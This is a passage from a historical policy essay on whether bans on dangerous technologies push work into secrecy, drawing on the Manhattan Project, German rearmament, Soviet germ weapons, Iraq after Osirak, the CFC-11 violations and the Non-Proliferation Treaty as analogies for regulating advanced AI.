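The Soviet Union had unusual advantages: it was an ally, and many of its spies were idealistic communists who thought they were helping to beat Hitler. Another country might have learned much less. Still, a project hidden from the public may not be hidden from a rival's intelligence service, and what the rival knows matters more to whether a treaty can work. The Soviets had no ban to enforce, so they used what they learned to build their own bomb.

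The Americans knew very little about Germany's bomb programme. According to *Are you really in a race?*, Germany decided in 1942 against a project on the American scale. Ord finds it puzzling that Britain and the United States did so little spying on the German programme before the Normandy landings of 1944. Fear of a German bomb therefore kept driving the American project for about two years after that decision. The consultants of 1946 worried that suspicion would push nations into secret programmes under a weak treaty. Suspicion had already done this during the war, when there was no treaty.

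### Whether secrecy made the work more dangerous

On 21 August 1945, six days after Japan's surrender, Harry Daghlian was stacking metal bricks around a ball of plutonium at Los Alamos to see how close he could bring it to a chain reaction. The bricks reflected neutrons back into the plutonium. He dropped one onto the pile, the reaction started, and he died of radiation poisoning 25 days later. Nine months after the accident, Louis Slotin was lowering a hollow metal cap over the same ball, using a screwdriver to keep it from closing. The screwdriver slipped, and he died nine days later.

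Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Companies Could Learn Safety Lessons from the History of Nuclear Weapons* argues that neither regulation nor international cooperation would do much for AI safety, because accidents happened even though states controlled nuclear technology. The two deaths at Los Alamos are poor support for that argument. The Army ran the secret weapons laboratory itself, and no independent regulator inspected it, so its accidents can't show that inspection fails.

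The evidence that secrecy caused the deaths of Daghlian and Slotin is also weak. Both were experts who knew what they were handling, and Slotin knew how Daghlian had died. An outside inspector might well have stopped Slotin from using a screwdriver, but a stricter boss at Los Alamos could have done the same. After his death, the laboratory switched from doing such experiments by hand to doing them by remote control.

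Compartmentalisation, Groves's rule that people should know only what their own job required, was a more direct danger. Richard Feynman, then a young physicist at Los Alamos, recalled decades later that staff at Oak Ridge had been told too little about the bomb to know that enriched uranium dissolved in water could start a chain reaction in much smaller amounts than they thought safe. They were planning to store it in a way that might have caused an accident. Los Alamos had to get permission to explain the physics to them, and the engineers then changed the plant. Feynman liked a good story and may have embellished this one. But if he was broadly right, secrecy created a hazard that Los Alamos could remove by explaining the physics, and a group hiding from its own government might not be able to get that kind of help.

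In September 1945, Vannevar Bush, who directed American war research, wrote to warn President Truman that the country could not keep scientific secrets from Russia without also keeping them from most American scientists.

Secrecy also made it harder to object to how the government used the bomb. In July 1945 Szilard and 69 colleagues signed a petition asking Truman not to use the bomb until Japan had heard the surrender terms and had a chance to accept them. *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2016) describes what happened to the petition. Relatively few people at any site knew enough about the project to consider signing. At Oak Ridge the military stopped the petition from circulating because it implied that a usable bomb existed. Groves made Szilard send it up the chain of command, then held it until August. An assistant to the Secretary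 of War filed it as secret, and Truman never saw it.

Truman might well have ignored Szilard's petition anyway, since the scientists advising the government had already rejected a demonstration of the bomb as an alternative to military use. But a secret programme gives its managers unusual power over which objections reach the people in charge, because a dissenter like Szilard can't go to a newspaper as he could in an open programme.

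### A treaty against fission weapons in 1939

If secrecy came from the war, what would a ban have changed? Governments trying to negotiate one after the French paper of April 1939 would have had a little over four months before the war began.

Few officials had heard of fission in 1939. When Fermi described it to the US Navy in March, the Navy only asked him to keep it informed. In October an Army officer told Szilard and his friends that it usually took two wars to find out whether a new weapon was any good, and that morale won wars anyway. Governments that thought a bomb was impossible might readily have signed a ban, since they would be giving up nothing, but they wouldn't have paid for inspectors. Germany might have signed too, but Hitler had taken the rest of Czechoslovakia in March, less than six months after the Munich agreement, so nobody would have put much faith in his signature.

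Inspectors would have found very little at first. By November 1941 the American uranium committee had approved sixteen projects costing about $300,000 in total, mostly at universities. An inspector would have seen physicists measuring blocks of graphite, which could just as well have been research on nuclear power. The work became easy to see once it reached industrial scale, with uranium from the Belgian Congo, heavy water from Norway and enormous plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford. But Groves began large-scale construction after the United States had entered the war, and no country at war would have let foreign inspectors into its weapons plants.

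Germany would probably have cheated on a ban, since it had started secret research by May 1939. Britain probably would have too. In early 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Britain, calculated that a bomb might need only a pound or two of the rare form of uranium, and secretly reported this to the government. No British minister who read that would have let Hitler pursue a bomb unopposed because of a treaty. The Americans would have had the same reason to pursue one.

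A treaty could still have slowed the American project a little. Wellerstein told Grace that the project's turning point came in 1941, when a visitor from Britain persuaded Bush and others that a bomb was practical. Until then Lyman Briggs, the head of the American committee, had kept Britain's report on the subject to himself. A treaty would have given cautious officials like him another reason to do nothing. If that had delayed the project by even six months, neither bomb would have been ready in August 1945.

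On the other hand, negotiating a ban on atomic bombs would have suggested to every general staff in Europe that one was worth investigating. Ord thinks the feasibility of a bomb was one of the most important secrets of the war, because governments were reluctant to pay for something that might never work. When hardly anyone believes a weapon is possible, a ban may be easy to agree on, but it may still be better not to publicize the weapon.

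Countries would probably have broken a 1939 treaty, and it would probably have done little to stop the bomb. But it would not have driven the work underground, because Germany, Britain and the United States all hid their work without a treaty and could hardly have hidden it more.

### Objections to the comparison

The Manhattan Project has become a standard comparison for advanced AI, and many people dislike the comparison. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and she lists the main objections. Nuclear weapons are a narrow military technology, while AI has uses across the economy. AI is also digital and hard to detect, private companies do much of the research, and experts disagree far more about the risks. She replies that a comparison can be useful even where the two technologies differ, because people can learn from it that a nuclear policy would fail for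 AI.

An opinion piece in Common Dreams calls it "politically reckless" to treat the Manhattan Project as an example to follow, because doing so encourages another arms race. That objection doesn't settle whether anyone could hide such a project.

The most important difference for the argument about bans is that AI companies work in the open. They make money by spreading their products widely, while the nuclear establishment guards its weapons closely, as a 2026 article in War on the Rocks points out. An AI company that went underground would lose its customers and investors, which the Manhattan Project, secret almost from the start, never had. Another difference, according to Ord, is that the world was on the brink of total war in 1939. A government that fears a rival enough might still hide an AI project, and how well it could do so depends on chips and power supplies, which a later section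 discusses.

### What the example can support

The Manhattan Project shows that a rich state at war can hide a project with 125,000 workers from its own public for about three years. Critics of bans can fairly use it to question whether journalists and public records would catch a determined government. It is much weaker evidence about private groups, which lack a state's powers. The secrecy was also incomplete, since the Soviet Union knew about the American work before the largest plants existed.

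The Manhattan Project does not support the claim that bans cause secret projects. The Americans hid the bomb because they were afraid of Germany, and a treaty would not have made them less afraid. To show that a ban drove work underground, a critic needs an example of a country that did the work openly, or not at all, before the ban and then did it in secret because of the ban.

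## Whether bans caused secret weapons programmes in Germany, the Soviet Union and Iraq

Germany fought the First World War with aircraft, submarines, poison gas and a few tanks. In 1919 the victors imposed the Treaty of Versailles, which banned Germany from having any of them. Within a few years German officers were secretly training with some of these weapons in the Soviet Union. Critics of bans can cite this as a case of a ban driving a technology underground.

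The Soviet Union and Iraq also offer strong support for the view that bans drive weapons programmes underground. The Soviet Union expanded its germ weapons programme after signing the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, and Iraq began a secret effort to enrich uranium after Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in 1981. But a secret programme that follows a ban may be older than the ban, or much smaller than an open programme would have been. Judging a ban also requires knowing how long the programme stayed secret and whether hiding the work made it more dangerous.

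### Germany after Versailles

The Treaty of Versailles limited the German army to 100,000 men in ten divisions and abolished conscription and the General Staff. Allied inspectors could go anywhere in Germany at any time, as Tanner explains in *From Versailles to Baghdad* (1992). About 400 officers carried out 33,381 inspections over 39 and a half months, or roughly 28 a day.

By the spring of 1922 Germany had destroyed nearly six million rifles and 104,000 machine guns. A later general inspection found that it had complied in 95 percent of cases, but some of the remaining 5 percent were important. For instance, the General Staff still existed.

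E. J. Gumbel, a German statistician who had written about the army's secret forces in the 1920s, later studied how Germany evaded the treaty. *Inspection for Disarmament* (Melman, 1958), which includes his study, describes factories that made ordinary goods in the open and weapons out of sight. It also describes people hiding arms in hollow walls or keeping crates of them moving between railway depots. TribLive's *What Arms Inspections Wrought* adds that the government's liaison officers warned sites before the inspectors arrived.

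Gumbel concluded that extensive illegal arms production requires the complicity of at least part of a government. In Germany the army did much of the work, and according to Tanner it did not tell the country's political leaders how closely it was cooperating with the Soviet Union.

The arrangement gave the Soviet army access to German technology and the German army somewhere to test weapons and train crews beyond the inspectors' reach. The two armies worked on tanks at Kazan and poison gas at Saratov, and trained pilots at Lipetsk. German submarine crews trained in the Netherlands, Spain and Finland.

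Germany's secret rearmament was small. The flying school at Lipetsk trained at most a few hundred airmen in about eight years. Tanner argues that even if Germany had mobilised everyone it had trained illegally, its forces would have been smaller than France's active forces alone and would have lacked heavy weapons. In March 1935 Hitler announced conscription and an army of 36 divisions, which was more than three times what the Treaty of Versailles allowed and too large to build in secret.

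Germany's secret research probably mattered more than its secret soldiers. German companies and officers kept up with new designs for aircraft, armoured vehicles and chemical weapons, so Germany didn't have to start from nothing when it rearmed. They could pay for this partly because the Allies had rejected the French marshal Ferdinand Foch's proposal to control German military spending. Nobody can say how much time the research saved, and Tanner considers the effect of the violations on Germany's strength in the late 1930s debatable.

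The secret did not last long either. In June 1925 the Auckland Star's *Arms in Germany* (1925) reported that the control commission had accused Germany of hiding weapons and giving young men military training. In December 1926 German Social Democrats told the *Manchester Guardian* that the army had produced warplanes, bombs and poison gas in the Soviet Union and brought them into Germany. The charge was repeated in the German parliament, and the Soviets confirmed it.

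The Allies did nothing, and their inspectors left Germany within weeks. J. H. Morgan, a British member of the commission, believed that his government had agreed to withdraw them in return for the Locarno treaties of 1925, in which Germany accepted its western borders. The inspectors had found a good deal of Germany's secret work, and journalists found more, but the governments that had imposed the ban no longer wanted to enforce it. Germany's evasion is therefore poor evidence that inspectors can't find secret work.

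The Treaty of Versailles may have done more harm by angering Germans than by leading them to hide their weapons. General Wilhelm Groener, a former defence minister, blamed the end of conscription for sending young men into paramilitary groups, including the Nazis. He was not a neutral judge of whether Germany should have a large army, and unemployment gave young men another reason to join. But Tanner agrees that the political damage outweighed any gain in security. Foreign officers could search German factories at will, while the victors kept their own weapons and never carried out the general disarmament that the treaty had mentioned.

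So the ban helped create the motive for breaking it. That supports part of the critics' case, but mainly for bans that victors impose on a defeated country, because a rule that binds everyone equally would cause less resentment.

There is also some evidence that the hidden work was unsafe. TribLive mentions an explosion at a chemical factory that killed 11 people and revealed that Germany was still producing chemical weapons. But poison gas factories are also dangerous when they are legal, and Germany would probably have had more of them without the ban.

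### The Soviet Union after the Biological Weapons Convention

The Soviet Union had worked on germ weapons in secret since the 1920s, so the 1972 convention could not have driven the programme underground. Critics can argue, however, that the convention made the programme grow.

The timing gives them some support. Within about two years of signing, the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, an organisation that made vaccines and did other civilian work as cover for developing germ weapons. Its former first deputy chief, Kanatjan Alibekov (later Ken Alibek), who moved to the United States in 1992, said that it employed about 30,000 people at its peak. Biopreparat continued the weapons work until the early 1990s.

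The Soviet programme may have grown because the United States had just given up its own germ weapons. A weapon gives a country a greater advantage when its main rival has none, so a government willing to cheat had more to gain after the Americans stopped. If that was the Soviet reasoning, other countries' compliance encouraged the expansion, and the critics are right about this case.

Alibek described a different motive. He said that he and his colleagues had believed the American decision was a trick and that the United States was still working on germ weapons in secret. He changed his mind only when he toured American sites in late 1991 and saw no sign of an active programme. By his account, the convention didn't cause the Soviet programme, but it didn't relieve the fear behind it either.

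Genetic engineering also became possible in the early 1970s, and leading Soviet biologists told the government that it could produce better biological weapons. They wanted money for a field that Stalin's officials had badly damaged, and the military could provide it. This would probably have led to a larger programme even without a treaty.

It is hard to tell how much each of these reasons contributed. Inspectors could have reduced both the fear of American cheating and the opportunity for Soviet cheating, but the convention didn't provide for any. A country that suspected a violation could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Bernard Baruch had warned about this weakness in 1946.

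The United States joined the same convention. According to Infection Control Today, President Richard Nixon had ended the American programme in 1969, and nobody has shown that the country restarted it. If a ban on germ weapons were enough to make a superpower hide a programme, the Americans should have hidden one too. But the convention explains little of their restraint, since Nixon had acted three years earlier. He already had nuclear weapons and saw little need for germ weapons. American officials would also have found it harder to hide a large illegal programme from Congress and the press.

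#### The anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk

An anthrax outbreak that began in April 1979 killed nearly 70 people in Sverdlovsk, an industrial city in the Urals, according to Infection Control Today. Alibek told PBS Frontline that workers at a military laboratory had forgotten to replace a filter in an exhaust system, and that spores had escaped before anyone noticed. He guessed that hundreds of thousands could have died if the wind had been blowing towards the city, though the number would have depended on how much anthrax escaped.

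Soviet officials blamed the outbreak on contaminated meat. Investigators later found that most of the hospital records were missing or had been confiscated by the KGB, the security police, according to the Office of Justice Programs' summary of a book on the outbreak. American intelligence agencies suspected a leak from the laboratory, but they relied mostly on second-hand reports. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson doubted them at first, partly because an American professor living in Sverdlovsk at the time had noticed nothing unusual, according to the National Security Archive.

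Meselson took a team to Sverdlovsk in 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed. The team interviewed doctors, visited cemeteries and worked out where the victims had been. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip running south from the laboratory to the edge of the city. Livestock had died farther along the same line, which matched the wind direction shortly before the outbreak. In *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994) concluded that airborne anthrax from the laboratory had caused the deaths.

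The 1979 anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk is the best-documented case of a banned weapons programme killing members of the public, but it gives little reason to blame the ban. The laboratory dated from the 1940s and was secret long before the Biological Weapons Convention, and workers could have forgotten to replace a filter in a legal laboratory too. An independent safety inspector might have prevented the accident, but the Soviet military would be unlikely to have admitted one even if germ weapons had been legal.

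The convention gave the Soviet government an extra reason to lie, because admitting the cause would have meant admitting a violation. But the government was willing to hide accidents without that reason. In 1957 a tank of radioactive waste exploded at a plutonium plant in the same region, and the government hid the accident for about thirty years, although no treaty had banned the plant.

The Soviet Union hid Biopreparat much better than Germany hid its programme. Foreign governments had suspicions, but they got their first detailed account from inside only in 1989, when the scientist Vladimir Pasechnik defected to Britain. The treaty had no inspectors, and a huge Soviet programme ran for some fifteen years while other countries complied, which gives critics of bans a strong argument against trusting an unverified one. Still, the world might not have been safer without a ban, since a legal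 Soviet programme might have been just as large and the Americans would have had a reason to restart theirs.

### Iraq after the attack on Osirak

Israel's attack on Osirak was an attempt to deny Iraq a weapon by force, not a legal ban. Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty by 1970, so it had already promised not to build a bomb, and the attack did not change its obligations. Iraq's response is therefore evidence about the effects of bombing, but it is still relevant to bans because some people would use force against a country that broke one.

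On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli aircraft destroyed Iraq's French-built reactor before it started running. Fields reports in *Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981* that ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian died. Three months later Saddam Hussein brought back Jafar Dhia Jafar, a leading physicist whom he had imprisoned in 1979, and told him to help build a nuclear weapon in secret.

Reiter (2005), in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, reports that Iraq's nuclear programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion, which is more than 17 times the staff and 25 times the money. The Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux* gives a tenfold increase in both. Khidhir Hamza, a former Iraqi nuclear scientist, gave the same figures as Reiter in a 2003 interview, so they may rest largely on his word. Some of his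 former colleagues accused him of exaggerating his role, and Saddam's son-in-law called him a "professional liar", though two former American officials defended him. The programme certainly grew, but the exact figures are doubtful.

Jafar persuaded Saddam not to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. "Better we stay inside and learn how to deceive them," he said. International inspectors kept checking that the ruined reactor had not been rebuilt, while the new work continued at sites they didn't visit. The KGB taught the Iraqis to disperse and disguise their factories and to hide sources of heat from spy satellites. The programme stayed secret for about ten years, until United Nations inspectors uncovered it after the Gulf War of 1991.

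#### How close Iraq had been

Whether the attack made things worse depends on what Iraq could have done with the reactor. Jeremy Tamsett, who has defended the attack, estimated that the reactor could have produced 25 kilograms of plutonium a year. The other estimates that Reiter collects are much lower. Reiter says the most sophisticated kind of bomb requires 5 kilograms, but Iraq may not have been able to design one, so the waiting times in the table may be too short.

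| Whose estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to collect 5 kilograms |
|---|---|---|
| The CIA (1983) | 1 kg | 5 years |
| Iraqi scientists (1979) | 2 kg | 2 years and 6 months |
| France | 4 kg | 1 year and 3 months |
| Israel | 8 kg | about 7 months |
| Tamsett | 25 kg | about 10 weeks |

Reiter thinks Iraq could not have taken the plutonium unnoticed, though if it could have, even the lowest of these estimates would be alarming. French technicians were at the reactor every day, and inspectors planned to visit every two to four weeks. To produce enough plutonium for one bomb, workers would have had to move highly radioactive rods in and out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times. The reactor would also have used more fuel than normal research required, and France, which supplied the fuel, could have stopped sending it.

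Roger Richter, a former international inspector, was less confident. He pointed out that Iraq had kept inspectors away for several months after an Iranian air raid in 1980, saying the site was unsafe. Reiter replies that some French technicians stayed and that inspectors later accounted for all the fuel. This is a good answer, but it relies heavily on France, whose government might have been slow to act on a warning if it wanted to keep a valuable customer.

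Historians also disagree about whether there was a weapons programme to stop. Reiter writes that Saddam ordered his scientists to build a bomb in December 1979, but his source is Hamza's memoir. *Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011) used newer Iraqi sources and concluded that the attack on the Osirak reactor triggered a secret weapons programme that had not existed before. Braut-Hegghammer described the earlier effort as "both directionless and disorganized". However, in *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a policy brief for International Security, she writes that the reactor was meant to give Iraqi scientists experience they would need if Iraq later acquired a better reactor that nobody inspected.

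#### Whether the attack delayed a bomb

Tamsett mainly argues that Iraq had no bomb by 1991. Without the reactor, it had to switch from plutonium to enriched uranium, which proved extremely difficult. Braut-Hegghammer agrees that the new route was harder and slower. By August 1990, after nine years of work by a much larger staff, Iraq had one working centrifuge (a machine that enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas) and plans to build 1,000 more.

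Reiter answers that the lack of a bomb in 1991 doesn't prove the attack worked, since inspectors would have stopped Iraq from using the reactor's plutonium anyway. Iraqi scientists also hadn't finished designing a weapon, and they would have needed a design whether they used plutonium or uranium. He cites an estimate by David Albright, a former weapons inspector, that without the Gulf War Iraq could have had enough enriched uranium for two bombs by 1995 and, by 1997, enough for three more every year.

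If Reiter is right about the inspectors, Iraq replaced a reactor that could not have given it a bomb with a hidden programme that eventually could have. People also felt safer than they were. President Bill Clinton later said the attack had been "a really good thing" because it kept Saddam from developing nuclear power. Hiding the work made it more dangerous in this case, because the inspectors were no longer looking in the right places.

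It is less clear that Iraq would have kept its nuclear work in the open if Israel had left the reactor alone. Hamza said in 2000 that Iraq had decided to build a small secret reactor because international restrictions were too tight. If that is true, even peaceful inspection pushed some work underground. But Hamza's reliability is again in question, and the secret reactor never got beyond theoretical studies. Reiter accepts that successful inspections might eventually have led Iraq to start a secret programme, though probably later than it did.

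Iraq had other reasons to increase its spending. It had been at war with Iran since September 1980 and had worried about Israel's nuclear weapons for a decade. The attack explains the timing of Jafar's release and the move into secrecy better than it explains all of the growth over the next nine years.

Braut-Hegghammer's brief suggests that the effect of such an attack depends on how advanced the country's weapons programme is. A country with very little equipment may decide that rebuilding would cost too much, while one that can already produce the material for a bomb may hurry to build one. Iraq was somewhere between the two. The hypothesis is plausible, but there have been too few attacks of this kind to test it well.

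### What caused the secrecy

All three governments had a strong reason to want the weapons. Germany felt exposed to France, the Soviet Union distrusted the United States, and Iraq feared both Israel and Iran. The Treaty of Versailles made Germany feel more exposed, and the attack on the Osirak reactor increased Iraq's fear, but the rivalries predated both events.

The inspections also had large gaps, and a government that wanted to cheat could see where they were. Allied officers could search Germany but not the Soviet Union, and they left in 1927. Nobody inspected Soviet laboratories, and inspectors in Iraq visited the sites it had declared.

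Those who broke the bans also had state protection. The German army, the KGB and Saddam's government could provide land, money and cover stories, and could punish anyone who talked.

Melman describes one case that partly contradicts Gumbel's view that secret arms production needs a government. When Britain ruled Palestine, the underground Jewish army, the Haganah, made weapons illegally for about twenty years. British forces could search roads, ports and houses, yet they found no more than 1 percent of the arms that it made or smuggled in. The Haganah had no recognised state behind it. It did have a shadow government and the loyalty of most of the Jewish population, and Melman's informants knew of no proven British agent inside it. (Many of them had run the operation themselves, so they may have remembered it as more watertight than it was.)

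The Haganah's workshops had at most a little over a hundred workers each, and the largest weapons they made were mortars. Melman asked three teams of technically trained people to plan ways of evading a disarmament treaty, and they expected that larger, more complicated weapons such as long-range missiles would be very hard to produce secretly, even with ingenious methods. One team thought a country would do better to hide existing weapons before the inspectors arrived, and Melman agreed.

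Germany is the only one of the three countries where a legal ban clearly turned open work into secret work. Without the ban, German officers would have had no need to go to Kazan or Lipetsk, and they could have trained many more tank crews and pilots at home. The Soviet Union would still have had a secret germ weapons programme without the Biological Weapons Convention, though perhaps a smaller one if the Soviets had expanded theirs to exploit American restraint. Without the Non-Proliferation Treaty, Israel would still have bombed Iraq's reactor, and Iraq would still have had good reason to hide the next one.

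## Bans that largely held, and why

Around 2013, someone in eastern China began making large amounts of CFC-11, a gas used to blow insulating foam, three years after a worldwide ban on producing it had taken full effect. Chinese factories had made CFC-11 legally before the ban, and the treaty led to secret production, as the Treaty of Versailles had led to secret German rearmament. But scientists detected the gas in the air and traced much of it to two Chinese provinces, and the extra emissions then largely stopped.

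Nuclear weapons and gene-edited babies have also stayed rare, long after people learned how to make them. Most governments have promised not to build nuclear weapons, and many forbid creating gene-edited babies, but it is harder to say how much of this rarity is due to the bans.

### How the ozone treaty worked

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once cooled refrigerators, propelled hair spray and filled foam. They drift up into the stratosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields the ground from ultraviolet light. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, industrial countries first promised to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s. They later agreed to end almost all production by 1996, and developing countries had until 2010.

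*Unfinished business after five decades of ozone-layer science and policy* calls governments' willingness to revise the Montreal Protocol central to its success. Governments could sign a modest agreement in 1987, before they knew how well industry would cope, and tighten it once they did.

The treaty also addressed the risk that the CFC trade would move to countries that had not joined. Its members stopped buying CFCs from those countries, and later stopped selling to them. A country that stayed out to profit from CFCs could trade them only with other non-members, whose number shrank every year. Eventually every member of the United Nations joined.

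Developing countries had a reasonable complaint about the Montreal Protocol, since they had done little of the damage to the ozone layer and would now have to buy more expensive chemicals. From 1991, a fund paid for by richer countries covered the extra cost of converting developing countries' factories. Without it, some of them might have decided that staying outside the treaty was cheaper.

Phasing out CFCs was easier because relatively few sources produced them and because chemical companies found substitutes they could sell at a profit to the same customers. The first substitutes, called HCFCs, also damage ozone, though much less, so the Montreal Protocol is phasing them out too. According to *A renewed rise in global HCFC-141b emissions between 2017–2021*, industrial countries had until 2020 and developing countries have until 2030, with small exceptions for servicing old equipment.

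People still disagree about which of these features mattered most. The substitutes probably did the most to get companies to comply, but the treaty gave companies a reason to develop them by guaranteeing that their customers would soon need something else.

### How scientists found the hidden CFC-11

Old foam leaks CFC-11 for decades, so emissions continue after production stops, but they should shrink as less of it remains in the foam. *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2018) reported that emissions had instead risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, give or take 5,000, although countries had reported almost no production since 2006. The amount of CFC-11 in the air had fallen steadily from 2002 to 2012, and then the decline slowed by about half.

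The team had two clues to the source of the gas. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had grown by half, which suggested a source in the north. And at the Mauna Loa Observatory in Hawaii, autumn air with extra CFC-11 also carried extra amounts of other industrial gases that come largely from eastern Asia, a pattern that was absent before 2013.

Montzka and colleagues concluded that somebody was probably producing CFC-11 without reporting it to the United Nations, because other explanations did not seem to account for the whole apparent rise in emissions. In the team's models, changes in how air moves between the stratosphere and the lower atmosphere could explain up to half of the rise, but not all of it. If demolition crews were releasing the gas from old buildings, emissions should have risen first in the countries that used most of the CFC-11 in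 the 1970s, but American emissions were falling. Some factories make a little CFC-11 by accident, but probably not enough to explain the rise, and they should capture most of it.

To find where the extra CFC-11 was coming from, Sunyoung Park, a geochemist at Kyungpook National University in South Korea, and her colleagues used measurements from Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, two stations close enough to catch plumes from the Asian mainland. They fed weather data into computer models to trace each plume to its origin, as Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China* explains. Their 2019 paper, *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, estimated that emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, with an uncertainty of 3,000 tonnes. Most of the increase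 came from around Shandong and Hebei provinces.

In 2021 scientists reported that global emissions had fallen by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, returning to roughly their level before the cheating began.

| Period | Global CFC-11 emissions, tonnes a year |
|---|---|
| Late 1980s (peak) | about 350,000 |
| 2002–2012 | 54,000 |
| 2014–2016 | 67,000 |
| 2018 | about 70,000 |
| 2019 | 52,000 |

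Emissions began to fall within about a year of the first public report, so exposure was probably a major reason. But eastern China accounted for only around 60 percent of the earlier rise, and nobody has located the rest with the same confidence. The estimates are uncertain enough that part of the missing share may not exist, or it may have come from places without a monitoring station nearby.

### How much the cheating mattered

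The hidden factories made more CFC-11 than was emitted, because most of the gas stays in the foam for years. By the start of 2020, they had added between 90,000 and 725,000 tonnes to the world's stock of CFC-11 in foam and equipment. If production ran for seven years, the factories put 13,000 to 104,000 tonnes a year into foam, on top of the roughly 13,000 that escaped each year. Their total annual output would then have been between about 7 percent and a third of the world's peak annual emissions.

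A third would be a lot of evasion. But a tonne of CFC-11 destroys the same amount of ozone whoever makes it, so the usual argument that hidden work is more dangerous than open work hardly applies. By the earlier rule for broken bans, this ban would backfire only if hidden CFC-11 were more than three times as harmful per tonne. And without a treaty, production would probably have grown beyond its peak.

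Critics could fairly answer that violators operated for several years before anyone reported them. Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China* (2019) quotes Ravi Ravishankara, an atmospheric scientist who was not involved in the research, on "the need for verification and continued vigilance". Verification is harder because the ban still lets factories produce CFCs as an ingredient for other chemicals, provided they use them up in the process. *Bayesian modeling of HFC production pipeline suggests growth in unreported CFC by-product* finds signs that this kind of production emits more CFCs than countries report. Scientists who detect CFCs in the air therefore have to work out whether they came from an illegal factory, a leaky legal one or an old refrigerator.

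### Counting bombs that nobody built

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, combines a ban with oversight. Its members may not build nuclear weapons, except for the five that had tested one before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. All members may run reactors for peaceful purposes, but those without weapons must open their nuclear work to inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report of 1946 had argued that leaving dangerous plants in national hands under such an arrangement would offer no security.

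The Non-Proliferation Treaty has done much better than expected. Nine states have nuclear weapons today. Besides the original five, these are India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined the treaty, and North Korea, which joined and then left. South Africa secretly built six bombs, dismantled them and joined in 1991. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine inherited Soviet weapons and gave them up. Ten countries, including South Africa, have built their own bombs, and at least 21 of the programmes that states started or considered never produced one.

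In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. This was a warning rather than a careful forecast, though people often use it to measure the success of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Many countries also lost interest because the weapons were expensive or because their rivals weren't building any.

*Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections. But North Korea made plutonium as a member and tested its first bomb three years after it left.

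According to the same article, the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu think such a treaty could work because inspections let governments see more of what their neighbours are doing, which makes cheating riskier. In their view, inspections also give an honest government less reason to fear that a neighbour is secretly ahead. The consultants raised the same point about suspicion as an argument against inspectors.

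#### Whether the treaty changed anyone's mind

A treaty's effect is hard to judge because governments choose whether to join. Suppose 90 of 100 countries have no interest in a bomb and all of them sign, while the ten that want one stay out and build it. The treaty would seem to work perfectly because no member has a bomb, even though it changed no country's behavior.

Statisticians have tried to correct for this. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* cites Fuhrmann and Lupu's summary of 13 quantitative studies, whose results varied. In their own 2016 study, Fuhrmann and Lupu tried to account for the greater likelihood that countries less interested in nuclear weapons will join the treaty, and still found that members were less likely to pursue them. This is some evidence that the treaty has an effect, but researchers can correct for a government's attitude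 only as well as they can measure it, and almost every country is now a member, which leaves very few outsiders for comparison. CSIS asks whether statistics can settle the question at all.

The main rival explanation is that the United States, rather than the ban itself, kept countries from building nuclear weapons. It promised to defend many of the countries that could most easily have built a bomb, including West Germany and Japan, and it could threaten to withdraw that protection. When South Korea tried to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium in the 1970s, American officials pressed it until it dropped the plan.

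Taiwan ratified the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1970 but worked on a bomb anyway. A senior scientist in the programme was informing the CIA, and American pressure stopped the work in 1988, when the United States made Taiwan close the reactor it would have needed.

American pressure did not stop Israel or Pakistan from building nuclear weapons, and neither had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Pressure may work better on treaty members because a member that cheats has broken a promise to all the others, so its allies can punish it without appearing to single it out. Another possible explanation is that countries determined to have a bomb did not sign. There are too few cases to tell these explanations apart.

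The Soviet Union mostly agreed with the United States that nuclear weapons shouldn't spread, even to their own allies, so a government that wanted them in the 1970s could seldom play one superpower off against the other. If the treaty depended on that agreement, it may be weaker in a world with more great powers competing for allies.

#### What inspectors changed after Iraq

Until 1991, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency mostly checked the sites and materials that a government had declared, so Iraq could hide a large nuclear programme at other sites. After the Gulf War, the Agency began to look for what governments had left out. Inspectors wiped surfaces for dust, because a few particles can reveal that somebody has enriched uranium or separated plutonium in a building. In 1992, analysis of such samples indicated that North Korea had extracted plutonium more often than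 it admitted.

In 1997 the Agency adopted a further agreement, the Additional Protocol. Countries that sign it must report on much more of the work behind a bomb, from uranium mines to the manufacture of centrifuge parts, and let inspectors visit other places at short notice. A country that cheats must then hide several stages of the work instead of just one, which is close to what the consultants wanted in 1946. But no country has to sign, which weakens the protocol.

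North Korea also shows how little detection can achieve by itself. Other governments had more than ten years' warning before its first test in 2006. They tried sanctions, threats and a deal to supply reactors, and North Korea built the bomb anyway. It had no powerful economy to lose, and neighbouring China did not want it to collapse.

### The scientist who broke the rule on embryos

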